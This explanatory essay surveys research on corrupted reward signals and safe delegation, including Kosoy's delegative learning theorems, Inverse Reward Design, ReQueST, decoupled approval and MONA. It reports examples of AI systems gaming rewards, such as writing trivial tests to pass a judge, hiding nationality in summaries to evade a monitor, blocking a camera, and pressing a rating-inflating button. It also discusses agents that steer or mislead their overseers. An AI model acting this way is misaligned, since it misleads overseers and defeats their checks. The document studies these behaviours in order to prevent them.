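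Suppose the robot works in a hotel with 40 rooms, each with a radiator. Under one hypothesis, radiators break its sensor, and the manager never sends it behind one. Under the other, the sensor works everywhere, and the manager sends it behind the radiator on 5% of delegations. The robot starts in the first room with the same settings as in the stove example.

If radiators break the sensor, the robot learns this after 90 delegations in the first room. It can then clean the open floor of the other 39 rooms and avoid their radiators without having seen the manager in those rooms. If the sensor works, the manager sends the robot behind the first radiator after about 20 delegations on average, and the robot then cleans behind the other 39 by itself. An agent that could go only where the manager had already gone would need about 800 delegations to cover all the radiators. Kosoy made the same point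 in a discussion of her work, saying that the regret bound in her theorem would grow with the number of states if the agent had to see each state before acting in it.

The agent can also combine actions in ways the advisor almost never would. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the advisor takes the right action at each step with 5% probability. The advisor would complete the plan about once in ten trillion attempts, but an agent that knows each action is safe can complete it every time. Containment guarantees that the plan is safe, because an action that never leads from an uncorrupt state to a corrupt one cannot do so as part of a longer plan either.

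So a rule against entering corrupt states restricts the agent much less than a rule against entering unfamiliar ones, but it makes the agent depend more on its hypotheses. Suppose that only the radiator in room 23 breaks the sensor, and the manager knows this. Neither of the robot's hypotheses describes such a hotel. The manager sends the robot behind the first radiator, and the robot concludes that all radiators are harmless. It later drives behind the one in room 23 without asking. An agent limited to places the manager had visited would not have gone there.

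The designers could add 40 hypotheses, each with a different radiator as the only faulty one. But the robot would then have to ask in every room again, which removes most of the benefit of generalising. Kosoy's rule lets the agent go further than Shah suggested, but only as far as its hypotheses correctly connect one place with another, so Shah's concern about where the right hypotheses come from still applies.

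### Caution about what the designers never considered

An agent can reason about whether its reward was meant to apply in a place without visiting it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat its specified reward as evidence about the intended reward. This evidence is good only for the environments the designer had in mind.

One of their examples of reward hacking is a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so it can collect more. Suppose the makers of our robot tested it only with its bin latched shut. In those tests, a reward for all dust that enters the bin would have produced the same behaviour as a reward for new dust only. The robot should therefore consider both equally likely to be what the makers wanted, even though they wrote down only the first. When it later finds its bin unlatched, it has reason to doubt that recycled dust is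 worth anything.

The method describes what happens in the environment by a list of features φ, such as the number of steps on grass, and a reward by a list of weights w, so that the total reward is w·φ. It assumes that a designer whose intended weights are w* tends to write weights w̃ that lead to good behaviour in the training environment M̃:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*·φ]).

The expectation is over what an agent following w̃ would do in M̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. The exact calculation is intractable because it involves planning for every reward the designer might have written. In one of the paper's approximations, the agent updates as if it had seen β demonstrations of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training.

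The agent must then take its uncertainty into account when choosing actions, and averaging over the possible rewards is not enough. Suppose reaching a target is worth 20 and each step reduces the reward by 1. The direct route takes six steps, one of them over lava, which was absent in training. A detour that avoids the lava takes nine steps. The evidence doesn't distinguish between lava weights of −50, 0 and +50.

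| Route | Lava worth −50 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +50 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −36 | 14 | 64 | 14 | −36 |
| Detour | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

An agent that maximises average reward over the possible weights crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent sample possible weights and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which here is the detour.

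One experiment measured how often a robot entered lava in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the version that modelled reward hacking, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took its reward literally might go to the lava if the lava was closer than the target, while a cautious robot preferred a target that both sensors recognised.

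The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when its features named the terrain types. In a harder version, the robot received only 50-dimensional readings, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. The method still helped when the designer fitted the reward directly to these readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was quite likely to label at least one lava square as the target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer the intended reward from behaviour on already classified terrain, and the classifier's labels are not a linear function of the raw readings.

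Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which route has the best worst case. The researchers found that comparing each route with typical behaviour in training worked best, probably because the training and test maps were very similar. They expected the best reference point to depend on the situation.

This agent does not have to maximise one fixed reward, which answers part of Shah's original objection. But it is more restrictive than Kosoy's agent in one respect, because it avoids anything whose value it can't infer, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. It also can't be expected to do well unless its hypotheses include a reasonable approximation to the intended reward.

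Later work kept the same approach to caution. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) likewise treats the specified reward as something to correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the agent's uncertainty to be used mainly for deciding what to ask the designer next. A person could then tell the robot that the gold is safe to collect.

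### Asking about places the agent has not entered

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method for asking such questions. The agent invents behaviour, shows it to a user, and learns from the user's judgements before it acts. They call the method ReQueST, and it has three stages:

1. The system collects data, for example by acting at random, and learns a model of how the world responds to actions.
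2. It uses this model to generate hypothetical behaviour. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict these labels.
3. Once the user is satisfied with the predictions, an agent uses the world model to plan for the highest predicted reward.

The second stage generates four kinds of example behaviour. Some examples maximise disagreement among the networks, and some are as different as possible from what the user has already labelled. Others minimise the predicted reward, which produces more examples of unsafe states. The rest maximise the predicted reward, which directly searches for reward hacking. If the networks wrongly predict a high reward for something, the system will tend to find it and show it to the user. A separate setting controls how realistic the examples must be.

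One experiment used a square area with a goal and a trap. The agent started near one corner in training and at the opposite corner in the test, where the trap lay close to its path. The first examples that maximised predicted reward were far beyond the goal, because the networks had learned that moving up and to the right was good and had extrapolated too far. An agent acting on these predictions would have gone to the wrong place. After the user labelled these examples neutral, later ones clustered inside the goal.

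ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, whose queries covered only states visited in training, didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

This shows that an agent can learn about a dangerous place without going there, but the experiment favoured ReQueST. The researchers deliberately placed the trap where the comparison methods would rarely find it, and described part of the setup as a sanity check. They wrote the world model for this task by hand. Programs that always gave the correct label stood in for users, and each result came from three runs. When the agent was tested from the same starting point as in training, ReQueST did about as well as the other methods or worse. ReQueST did outperform them in a car-racing game with images, where leaving out the examples with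 low predicted reward hurt its performance most.

The first stage isn't necessarily safe either, because an agent that collects its data by acting at random may enter the states it should only imagine. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations by experts instead, or reusing one world model for many tasks so that the agent has to take the risks of collecting data only once. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) says that the method had been demonstrated only in simulations with relatively simple dynamics, and that such world models can be hard to obtain for more complex scenes.

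By asking hypothetical questions, an agent can learn something about a place without going there. A person with an intact brain can say today that they don't want anyone to scramble it, so the agent needn't learn this from ratings they would give afterwards. The robot in the hall could ask its owner whether the sensor works behind the stove. If the owner answers correctly 99% of the time, two matching answers are stronger evidence than 90 delegations in which the owner stays in the hall. If both answers are that it does, the robot can go there with little risk. Kosoy's theorem does not include such questions, but the answers would come from an uncorrupt state, where she already assumes the advisor is reliable.

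The person still has to recognise corruption. A picture of the robot behind the stove with its display at 1 looks the same whether or not the sensor works, so an owner who doesn't know about the heat may label it good. Similarly, an advisor who saw Shah's paperclip gadget on the workbench and didn't recognise it as a self-replicating robot probably wouldn't recognise it in a simulation either, unless the simulation ran long enough to show what it does.

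## Learning the goal from the advisor instead of the reward signal

The robot that asks its owner about the space behind the stove learns something it could not learn from its reward signal. A more radical design removes the reward signal altogether. Kosoy described one in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (DIRL, 2017), shortly before she turned to agents that see a reward. In DIRL, the advisor knows how the world works and what the reward is, while the agent starts out knowing neither. The agent can still delegate, and it has to infer its goal from what the advisor does. Inferring a goal from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

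Each hypothesis now includes its own reward function, and two hypotheses may assign different rewards even to a state that both classify as uncorrupt. Kosoy's later setting does not allow this. The makers of the robot vacuum cleaner could therefore include one hypothesis in which only new dust earns reward and another in which all dust does. If the owner often has the chance to tip out the bin and never does, that is evidence for the first. Once the robot accepts that hypothesis, it has no reason to tip out the bin, because it has no sensor reading to maximise.

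### How rational the advisor must be

The advisor's choices are the agent's only evidence about the goal, so Kosoy needs a stricter condition on them. Let V(h) be the best score the agent can still get after a history h, and Q(h, a) the best score if it takes action a next. The difference V(h) − Q(h, a) is the loss from taking a. An advisor who takes a with probability α(a | h) is β-rational if, for every history and action,

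α(a | h) ≤ e^(−β[V(h) − Q(h, a)]) · max_b α(b | h).

The more value an action loses, the less likely the advisor must be to take it, relative to the advisor's favourite action, and β sets how quickly this likelihood falls. A trap may lose as much as 1, while a wasted step loses only about 1/t, where t is the planning horizon.

Under this condition, the action the advisor takes most often must be one of the best available. The owner who waits at the dock 98% of the time meets the 2019 theorem's standard of sanity but fails this condition. A robot that sees no reward would conclude that this owner wants it to stay at the dock. Kosoy later called the assumption rather strong and relaxed it in the setting where the agent sees the reward.

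Her theorem requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3). The agent estimates how much each action would lose, averaged over its current beliefs, and delegates if even the best-looking action would lose at least 1/(βt^(1/3)). This threshold balances two kinds of loss:

- **Acting alone:** the agent acts for about t steps that matter and loses less than the threshold on each, so it loses at most about t^(2/3)/β in total.
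- **Delegating:** each delegation removes uncertainty of at least the order of (β × threshold)², or t^(−2/3). The agent starts with a limited amount of uncertainty, so it delegates on the order of t^(2/3) times at most. The advisor's own imperfect choices lose on the order of 1/β each time, which again gives about t^(2/3)/β.

Raising the threshold would increase the first loss, and lowering it would increase the bound on the second. When the threshold balances the two, both vanish only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

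Kosoy illustrates the condition with three actions. One is a trap, one earns 0 for the step and one earns 1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Suppose the horizon t is a million steps and β is 100,000, which is ten times t^(2/3). An advisor who barely meets the condition takes the action that earns 1 about 52.5% of the time and the one that earns 0 about 47.5% of the time, and takes the trap with probability below e^(−100,000). So an advisor can waste almost half the steps and still meet the condition, provided the chance of taking the trap is extremely small.

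The agent soon learns which two actions are safe, but it keeps asking the advisor until it is at least 90% sure which of them is good. It reaches that point when the advisor has chosen one of them 22 more times than the other, which takes about 350 delegations on average. The agent then repeats that action forever. Its expected regret is about 0.1, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that it has settled on the idle action. This chance would remain about 10% at any horizon if β stayed at ten times t^(2/3), and would fall to about 1% if β rose to a hundred times t^(2/3).

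In this small world, an agent that kept delegating to the advisor for longer would do better, because each delegation does so little harm. The exponent 2/3 therefore comes from Kosoy's proof method, and other algorithms might work with a less rational advisor.

One reader asked how such an agent could avoid traps when its advisor always has some chance of entering one. Kosoy replied that the chance falls to zero as the horizon grows, because both the advisor and the agent become more careful when they have more to lose.

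Unlike the bound in the 2019 paper, this one has no unknown constant. Averaged over N hypotheses with |A| actions, the regret is at most

[1 + 1/t + 8|A|³ ln N / (e(1 − 1/e)²)] · t^(2/3)/β + (N − 1)/t^(1/3).

Suppose there are ten hypotheses and four actions, and β equals t, so the advisor may be only e (about 2.7) times as likely to take a best action as one that wastes a step. The bound then falls to 0.1 at a horizon of about 1.3 × 10¹² steps. As with the 2019 bound, an actual agent may do much better.

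### When the advisor is mistaken about the world

The theorem assumes that the advisor knows the world, which Kosoy admits is unrealistic. She also considers an advisor who has only beliefs about the world and acts rationally according to them. Suppose the owner is 95% sure that the bedroom is to the left of the dock and the stairs are to the right, and gives the remaining 5% to the reverse. The robot learns to go left because that is the best plan given the owner's beliefs. If the owner is wrong, the robot falls down the stairs.

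Kosoy proves that, as the horizon grows, the agent does as well as possible on average over the advisor's beliefs. This requires the agent to trust those beliefs from the start, meaning that if the advisor gives a world 5% probability, the agent must also give it 5% once it knows the advisor's beliefs. Kosoy considers this guarantee arguably the best anyone can expect, since an agent can't avoid a trap that neither it nor its advisor has any reason to suspect.

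The guarantee is stronger if the agent can safely learn which of the worlds the advisor considers possible is the real one. The agent then comes close to the best score in that world, even where the advisor was unsure. This would apply if the owner didn't know which of two bedrooms was dustier, but not if the owner didn't know where the stairs were.

A person may also get better at a task while the agent watches, but most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person already acts nearly optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats this assumption as a serious limitation and formalises the problem of inferring preferences from someone who is still learning.

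### Corruption as an avoidable event

Removing the reward signal doesn't remove corruption, because someone can still sabotage the channel that carries the advice, or manipulate or replace the advisor. Kosoy represents corruption in DIRL as an event that, once it has happened, can't be undone. The event is avoidable if some way of acting meets two conditions as the horizon t grows:

- The agent obtains nearly the best possible value.
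- The probability that the event happens within the first D(t) steps falls to zero, for some D(t) that grows faster than t.

Rewards later than D(t) barely affect the score, so the second condition covers all the time that matters.

Kosoy then requires the advisor to act as if the agent would perform as badly as possible once corruption occurred. The proof replaces everything after corruption with the lowest reward the agent could expect from that point. The rest is much like the proof for the later setting, where a dead end replaces the corrupt states. Because corruption is avoidable, the replacement hardly changes the best attainable score.

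One reader objected that this definition of "avoidable" is almost empty for events that do no lasting damage. Suppose someone throws a brick at the agent's face on the second step, and the agent could dodge it without losing much. The reader imagined policies under which the brick always hits, set D to 1 for every horizon, and concluded that the hit would count as avoidable even though it always happens.

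This misreads the definition, because D must grow faster than the horizon and so can't stay at 1. Policies that let the brick hit therefore fail the second condition, while policies that dodge it pass, so the definition correctly counts the hit as avoidable. If the agent had no way to dodge, no policy would pass, even if the brick did no harm.

Kosoy's theorem limits how much value the agent loses, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid the event. If every way of acting after the event earned the same reward, the event could happen every time without increasing the agent's regret.

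Kosoy herself thought the requirement on the advisor was much too strong. By the time corruption occurs, the agent may know enough to detect it and continue without advice. Even an agent that has only its prior can usually avoid the worst possible behavior. She also wanted to allow for degrees of corruption.

Her follow-up post of November 2017, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, does this by separating an action's true loss from how strongly the advisor avoids it. The advisor's behaviour defines a number L(h, a), which is 0 for the favourite action and satisfies

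α(a | h) = e^(−βL(h, a)) · max_b α(b | h).

An action the advisor would never take has infinite L. The advisor no longer has to judge every action correctly, but for any way the agent might act, the expected total of L over time, with later steps discounted, must be at least as large as the expected total of the true losses. This only has to hold in the long-horizon limit. An advisor may therefore underrate losses after becoming corrupt, as long as they were sufficiently averse to the actions that led to the corruption.

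Suppose that after the robot enters the sunlit passage, the owner underrates the loss from each later action by up to a tenth of a step's reward. Over the horizon, these errors could add up to a tenth of the attainable score, so the owner must avoid the passage as strongly as if entering it cost an extra 0.1. With β at 100,000, entering is then e^(−10,000) times as likely as the owner's favourite action, which in practice means the owner never enters. The new definition permits partial corruption, but if the corruption lasts, the advisor must avoid it almost as strongly as under the old definition.

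### Feedback about other states

A DIRL agent avoids its own sensor's errors by relying on the advisor. Another option is to keep the reward signal but obtain it from elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state may receive information about the reward of another. This is meant to give the agent an independent check on inflated rewards, which it otherwise lacks. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone what the reward for showering is, instead of relying on the reward it observes in the shower.

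Their smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either reading could be wrong, so the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). With decoupled feedback, the agent can observe both rewards from each state. If it observes (0, 1) from both, those must be the true rewards, since otherwise both states would be corrupt.

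Everitt and colleagues generalise this to at most q corrupt states. An agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state certified as safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote. With two corrupt states, for example, it needs observations from five states, so that at least three are correct. Once it knows the true rewards, the agent can achieve sublinear regret.

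Decoupling alone doesn't escape the no-free-lunch theorem, because all the states might be corrupt in the same way and give the same wrong answers. A limit on the number of corrupt states isn't enough for an ordinary learner either, so the agent needs both. The result also assumes a world without traps, and the agent in the proof explores at random, which would be disastrous where it could fall down stairs.

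The corruption has to depend on where the agent is, not on which state it is asking about. This is plausible for a faulty sensor, but less so for a person with a mistaken view of showers, who will give the same wrong answer from every room.

Watching a person act provides some information about other states, but often too little. In another example by Everitt and colleagues, a robot can go to either of two states, or wait and let a person's action influence where it goes next. While in the second state, the robot always sees the person trying to keep it there. Either it sees correctly, or it misperceives the person, who actually wants it in the first state. The robot would observe the same things in both cases, and the person can't influence whether it leaves the first state. If the robot considers faulty perception unlikely, it will settle in the second state, which may be the wrong one.

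Delegation would solve this particular problem. If the robot could let the person decide in the first state, the person would keep it there if the first hypothesis were true and send it to the second state if the other were true. The robot would then have evidence from a state where it perceives the person correctly.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues apply decoupling to actions. The agent asks its user how desirable an action would be, given its long-term consequences, and learns to choose the action with the highest approval. At each step, it draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and asks about the other.

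Suppose the robot can either clean or press a button that adds 10 to whatever rating reaches the robot. The user rates cleaning at 1 and pressing the button at 0. A robot that asks about the action it has just taken receives 1 for cleaning and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press.

Now suppose the robot asks about an action drawn independently of the one it takes, and presses the button half the time. Questions about cleaning return 6 on average, and those about pressing return 5. The button raises both averages equally, so cleaning stays ahead by 1 and the robot learns to clean. The same reasoning shows that the average learning update is what it would be without tampering. The user has to know which action is better, but doesn't have to recognise that pressing the button is tampering.

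The proof requires the tampering to add the same amount to every answer. If pressing the button instead made the user favor pressing it, it might add 10 only to the ratings for pressing. Questions about pressing would then return an average rating of 5 and questions about cleaning only 1, so the robot would learn to press. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption violate their assumption.

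Their 2020 experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D environment designed for studying tampering, with an artificial approval signal instead of a person. Standard agents learned to tamper, while decoupled agents avoided it and still performed the task well. In one version of the algorithm, however, the agent tampered again without a correction for how often it asks about each action.

### Approval without regard to outcomes

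Uesato's agent considers only the approval for its next action and not the rewards that may follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied this short-sightedness as a defence in its own right. Shah, who had questioned Kosoy's approach, was the senior author. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

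where r is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add up the rewards of all later steps as well.

MONA targets reward hacks that take several steps, none of which is enough by itself. An agent trained with it gains nothing from using its first step to prepare a hack for the fifth, unless the overseer approves of that first step anyway. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the hack for this to hold. The MONA paper shows that such an agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, but not future states or rewards.

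MONA was tested in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An automated judge checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

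In the second, the model summarised a loan application, then decided on it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, though the researchers had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing identical finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.

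The third was a grid world where the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead would block the camera with one box and then push both in. The short-sighted agent pushed in only one box, as intended. When the approval was noisy, the agent often had to plan somewhat further ahead to succeed, but with a suitable planning length it could still do so without hacking.

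All three environments were small, and the researchers built them to encourage hacking. For the programming task, they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. They also point out that MONA doesn't stop hacks that take a single step, such as a program that looks up each expected answer.

The method also gives up some performance because the agent has no incentive to learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. The agent can still improve on its overseer. If the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert on the specified reward. The researchers nevertheless advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they expected monitoring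 to be enough.

To prevent reward hacking, the overseer has to base approval on whether a step looks sensible beforehand, not on how well it turned out. In one variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision after each summary, and the approval depended on the result. The agent learned to hide nationality in its summaries in a way that the frozen copy could detect, and the reward hacking returned.

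Farquhar and colleagues' safest option is to approve an action only if it would help the overseer complete the task personally, much like Kosoy's rule that an agent may do only what its advisor might have done. Farquhar and colleagues think their option is probably too restrictive, because people can often judge a plan that they couldn't have produced. A looser rule would allow more useful plans but would also bring back Shah's worry about a gadget that the overseer approves without understanding.

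*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up by an independent researcher, replaced the ideal approval in the box-pushing task with approval learned by a model. In its best calibrated run, the agent never hacked its reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Heath attributes the low rate to insufficient optimisation. These were small pilot runs, but they suggest that a learned overseer can easily make an agent safe by making it ineffective.

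### Influence over the goal being learned

An agent that learns its reward function while acting may prefer to learn one that is easier to maximise. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Stuart Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent can steer it towards such a reward function.

Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want the living room or the attic cleaned. It can earn 0.9 per step if its goal is the living room but only 0.3 if it is the cramped attic. In the morning, the owner says truthfully which room matters, but in the evening the owner is tired and always says "living room".

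If the robot's goal is whatever the owner tells it, asking in the morning gives an expected reward of 0.6 and asking in the evening gives 0.9, so the robot waits until evening. Suppose the robot instead treats the answer as evidence about what the owner already wants, and knows that the owner is tired in the evening. It would then learn nothing by asking in the evening. It would clean the living room and be right half the time, for an expected reward of 0.45. Asking in the morning still gives 0.6, so the robot asks then.

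Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if it consists of learning facts about the world, and show that such a process can't be rigged. DIRL has this form because each hypothesis contains a fixed reward function, and the agent's actions don't change which hypothesis is true. Before asking a question, a Bayesian agent expects its probability for each goal to stay the same on average, so it can't plan to raise the probability of an easy goal. The same holds for an agent that uses decoupled feedback as evidence about a fixed true reward.

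This protection depends on how the designers define the goal. If a hypothesis defines the reward as whatever rating the owner gives at the time, changing the owner's mind serves the goal, and the agent will try to do it. Uesato's assistant, which could make its user easier to please, would have this problem if it maximised future ratings. Decoupled approval removes the incentive to influence the owner only when that influence raises all ratings equally. MONA removes the incentive to change future approval, but the agent can still gain by winning over the overseer now.

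An agent may believe corrupt evidence even if it has no motive to corrupt it. The robot that misperceives a person in the second state treats everything it sees as evidence about a fixed goal, so it has no reason to seek out misleading observations. It still settles in that state because everything it observes there suggests that this is what the person wants.

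## Advisors who make mistakes or can be misled

Kosoy's 2019 theorem requires an advisor who never enters a trap, and her earlier result on corruption also requires one who never leads the agent into a corrupt state. A reader commenting on her 2018 research agenda asked why anyone should assume that such an advisor exists. The reader argued that an advisor who avoids every catastrophic action would have to understand a good deal about how the AI makes decisions, including its model of the world, which affects which actions are catastrophic. The reader also asked whether Kosoy was assuming that people could see inside the AI's reasoning, or that they could build up a competent overseer in stages.

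Kosoy saw this as a problem with handovers. Suppose the owner of a household robot would clean a boiler by taking out a safety valve, clearing the pipe behind it and putting the valve back. The robot does the first two steps exactly as the owner would, then delegates to the owner. The boiler looks ready to use, so the owner lights it. Working alone, the owner would have remembered that the valve was out. In principle, the owner could infer from the record of past actions what the robot was in the middle of doing, but Kosoy pointed out that this kind of inference is computationally intractable. So an advisor who is sane when working alone may not be sane when sharing the work with an AI, even one that copies them perfectly.

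Her remedy was the diary she later described to Shah, in which the advisor and the robot both record their reasoning. The diary counts as part of the environment. The designers would build into the agent's prior the rules for using the diary and the assumption that writing in it has no side effects on the world. An owner who read "valve out, pipe clear, valve goes back next" would know not to light the boiler.

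The reader thought this answered only part of the objection. An AI might be carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, and an advisor who doesn't understand reactors won't act sanely around a half-built one. The AI could explain the plan in the diary first, but then the diary is just a form of transparency. Kosoy more or less agreed, but found it interesting that the designers wouldn't need a separate technique for transparency. The advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of reactors, so the AI wouldn't either.

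She hoped to turn this into a formal analysis, but she offered only an informal argument in the discussion. The argument no longer requires the advisor to understand the AI's reasoning unaided, but it still relies on them to stop whenever the diary leaves them confused.

### Disasters the advisor cannot prevent

Kosoy conceded in 2017 that the condition is unrealistic for humans. Her main concern was that it assumes away the job she most wants an AI to do, preventing catastrophes.

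To see why the condition is so demanding, suppose gas is leaking into a house, which has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding at every step. An owner who spends a step thinking loses, on average, a millionth of the house's entire future value. A longer horizon makes the loss from waiting negligible for a robot at its dock, but not for the owner, because an explosion destroys all the later value too. Hesitating is therefore unsafe by Kosoy's definition, and a locally sane owner has to take the best available action against the leak at every step. Her own example of a latent catastrophe is an unfriendly AI that someone might create at any moment. She expects a well-designed AI to block such a system, which its human advisor could not do alone.

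Her post of November 2017, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, relaxes the condition for this purpose. It divides the uncorrupt states into safe ones, where no catastrophe threatens, and dangerous ones, where one does. In the safe states, the advisor still has to be as careful as before. In the dangerous states, the post makes three allowances, using a small probability δ:

- At each step, with probability up to δ, something disastrous may happen whatever anyone does.
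- At each step, also with probability up to δ, the advisor may do anything at all, including something that leads to a corrupt state.
- The rest of the time, the advisor may dither, as long as they take no action that would cause a lasting loss if the disasters in the first item could not happen. They must also take the best action with probability above ε.

In return, the post assumes that the best policy eventually reaches a safe state unless one of these rare disasters happens first. τ̄ is the average number of steps the policy needs to get there.

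The theorem makes the same assumptions about the list of hypotheses as the earlier result on corruption. The agent's regret is then at most of the order of

max(δ/(1−γ), 1) · (τ̄(1−γ))^(1/4) + τ̄δ.

The ratio δ/(1−γ) is roughly the number of disasters to expect within one planning horizon if the danger continued. In the cases that interest Kosoy, this number is large and the way out is short compared with the horizon. The bound then simplifies to

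δ · τ̄^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(−3/4).

The proof first considers idealised worlds without the random disasters and the advisor's slips. It turns corrupt states into a dead end, as before. It also adds a second version of every hypothesis, in which safe states always give a reward of 1 and dangerous states give at most ½. In this version, the agent loses at least half a unit of reward on each step it spends in danger, so an agent with low regret must reach safety reasonably soon. The ordinary delegation theorem limits the regret to the order of (τ̄(1−γ))^(1/4). Multiplying this by the horizon, 1/(1−γ), limits the number of steps the agent spends in danger. On each of those steps, something goes wrong with probability about δ, and the proof treats that as losing all reward.

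Suppose the horizon is 10¹² steps, the way out takes 10,000 steps, and a disaster strikes once in 10¹¹ steps on average. With the unknown constant set to 1, the agent is in danger for at most about 10¹⁰ steps, so it has at most about a 10% chance of disaster and a regret of about 0.1. If the reward is 1 per step until a disaster and 0 afterwards, someone who never found the way out would score only about 0.09.

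Unlike the bounds for sane advisors, this one gets worse as the horizon grows if δ stays the same. An agent with a longer horizon is more careful about discarding hypotheses, so it asks more questions, and the danger continues while it asks. If the horizon in this example were ten times longer, the bound would be about 0.56. For regret to vanish, disasters have to become rarer as the agent plans further ahead. At one step per second, a disaster every 10¹¹ steps is one about every 3,000 years, which is much rarer than the emergencies most people would want help with. The agent's actual regret may be much lower than the bound.

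### Finding the code

The post illustrates the theorem with a search for a secret string of zeros and ones, pictured here as a code that shuts off the gas. At each step, someone may add a digit or delete the last one. Pressing another digit after the code is complete confirms it. The right code ends the danger permanently, and a wrong one sets off the explosion.

Suppose the code has 20 digits and each step carries a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion. The owner doesn't remember the code and presses the three keys at random while it is incomplete. But they recognise the right code once it is complete, and then confirm it 10% of the time and otherwise delete a digit. If the complete code is wrong, they almost always delete a digit. An owner working alone would need about 80 million steps on average to first reach the right code, which is 80 times the average wait for an explosion.

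The robot now has a list of ten candidate codes, one of which is right. It draws one and enters all 20 digits itself, because the owner might press any key while the code is incomplete. Under the other nine hypotheses, the owner would not confirm this code, so the robot delegates that step. If the code is wrong, the owner deletes a digit, and the robot puts it back and delegates again. With a removal threshold of 0.001, the robot gives up on the first code after 45 refusals. Even if it tried all nine wrong codes first and spent 1,000 steps on each, the chance of an explosion in that time would be under 1%. The robot could also discard the right code if the owner fails to confirm it too many times, but that risk is also under 1%.

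In the post's general version, the code gets longer while the danger per step falls and the horizon grows. The agent's chance of a catastrophe then approaches 0, while the chance for the advisor working alone approaches 1. MIRI presents this as the main improvement over the standard theory, in which the agent could not mitigate catastrophes that its advisor could not.

The robot does better than its owner here for two reasons. It works systematically while the owner presses keys at random, an advantage we would hope for in a more capable agent. But it also has a list of ten codes, while the owner is searching among about a million. The theorem assumes that the number of hypotheses stays fixed as the code gets longer. A robot that started with all of the roughly one million possible codes would have to get through tens of millions of refusals, and the house would probably explode before it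 finished.

The owner in the example must also be able to tell a right code from a wrong one. The post compares the agent with the approval-directed agent proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which does what its overseer would approve of. In this comparison, each string of digits corresponds to a plan that the advisor may approve or reject. So the theorem is useful when the advisor cannot find a good plan but almost never approves a fatal one.

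The requirement on safe states, which Kosoy considers reasonably realistic, also depends on the advisor's approval. Roughly, it means that the agent can "rearrange the universe" in a way that the advisor would endorse, that destroys little value, and that leaves no impending catastrophe the advisor couldn't handle. The agent might do this by building other agents and destroying itself. After the rearrangement, the agent's actions have no effect, so the advisor's conduct no longer matters. Because so much depends on the advisor's endorsement, it is important to know whether the agent could obtain it by misleading the advisor.

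### The unrecognised gadget

In Shah's example, the advisor doesn't recognise that a paperclip gadget is a self-replicating robot. Shah described the weakness as vulnerability to "nearest unblocked strategies", meaning that when people block one harmful plan, an AI still pursuing the same result picks the most similar plan they haven't blocked. He did not think delegation would help.

The catastrophe theorem allows an advisor to make mistakes only if they are rare at every step, whatever the situation. A misled advisor can keep making the same mistake. For example, someone who thinks the gadget is a paperweight might switch it on half the time. The chance of a fatal action in that state is then 0.5 rather than one in a hundred billion, so the advisor doesn't meet the theorem's condition and the guarantee doesn't apply.

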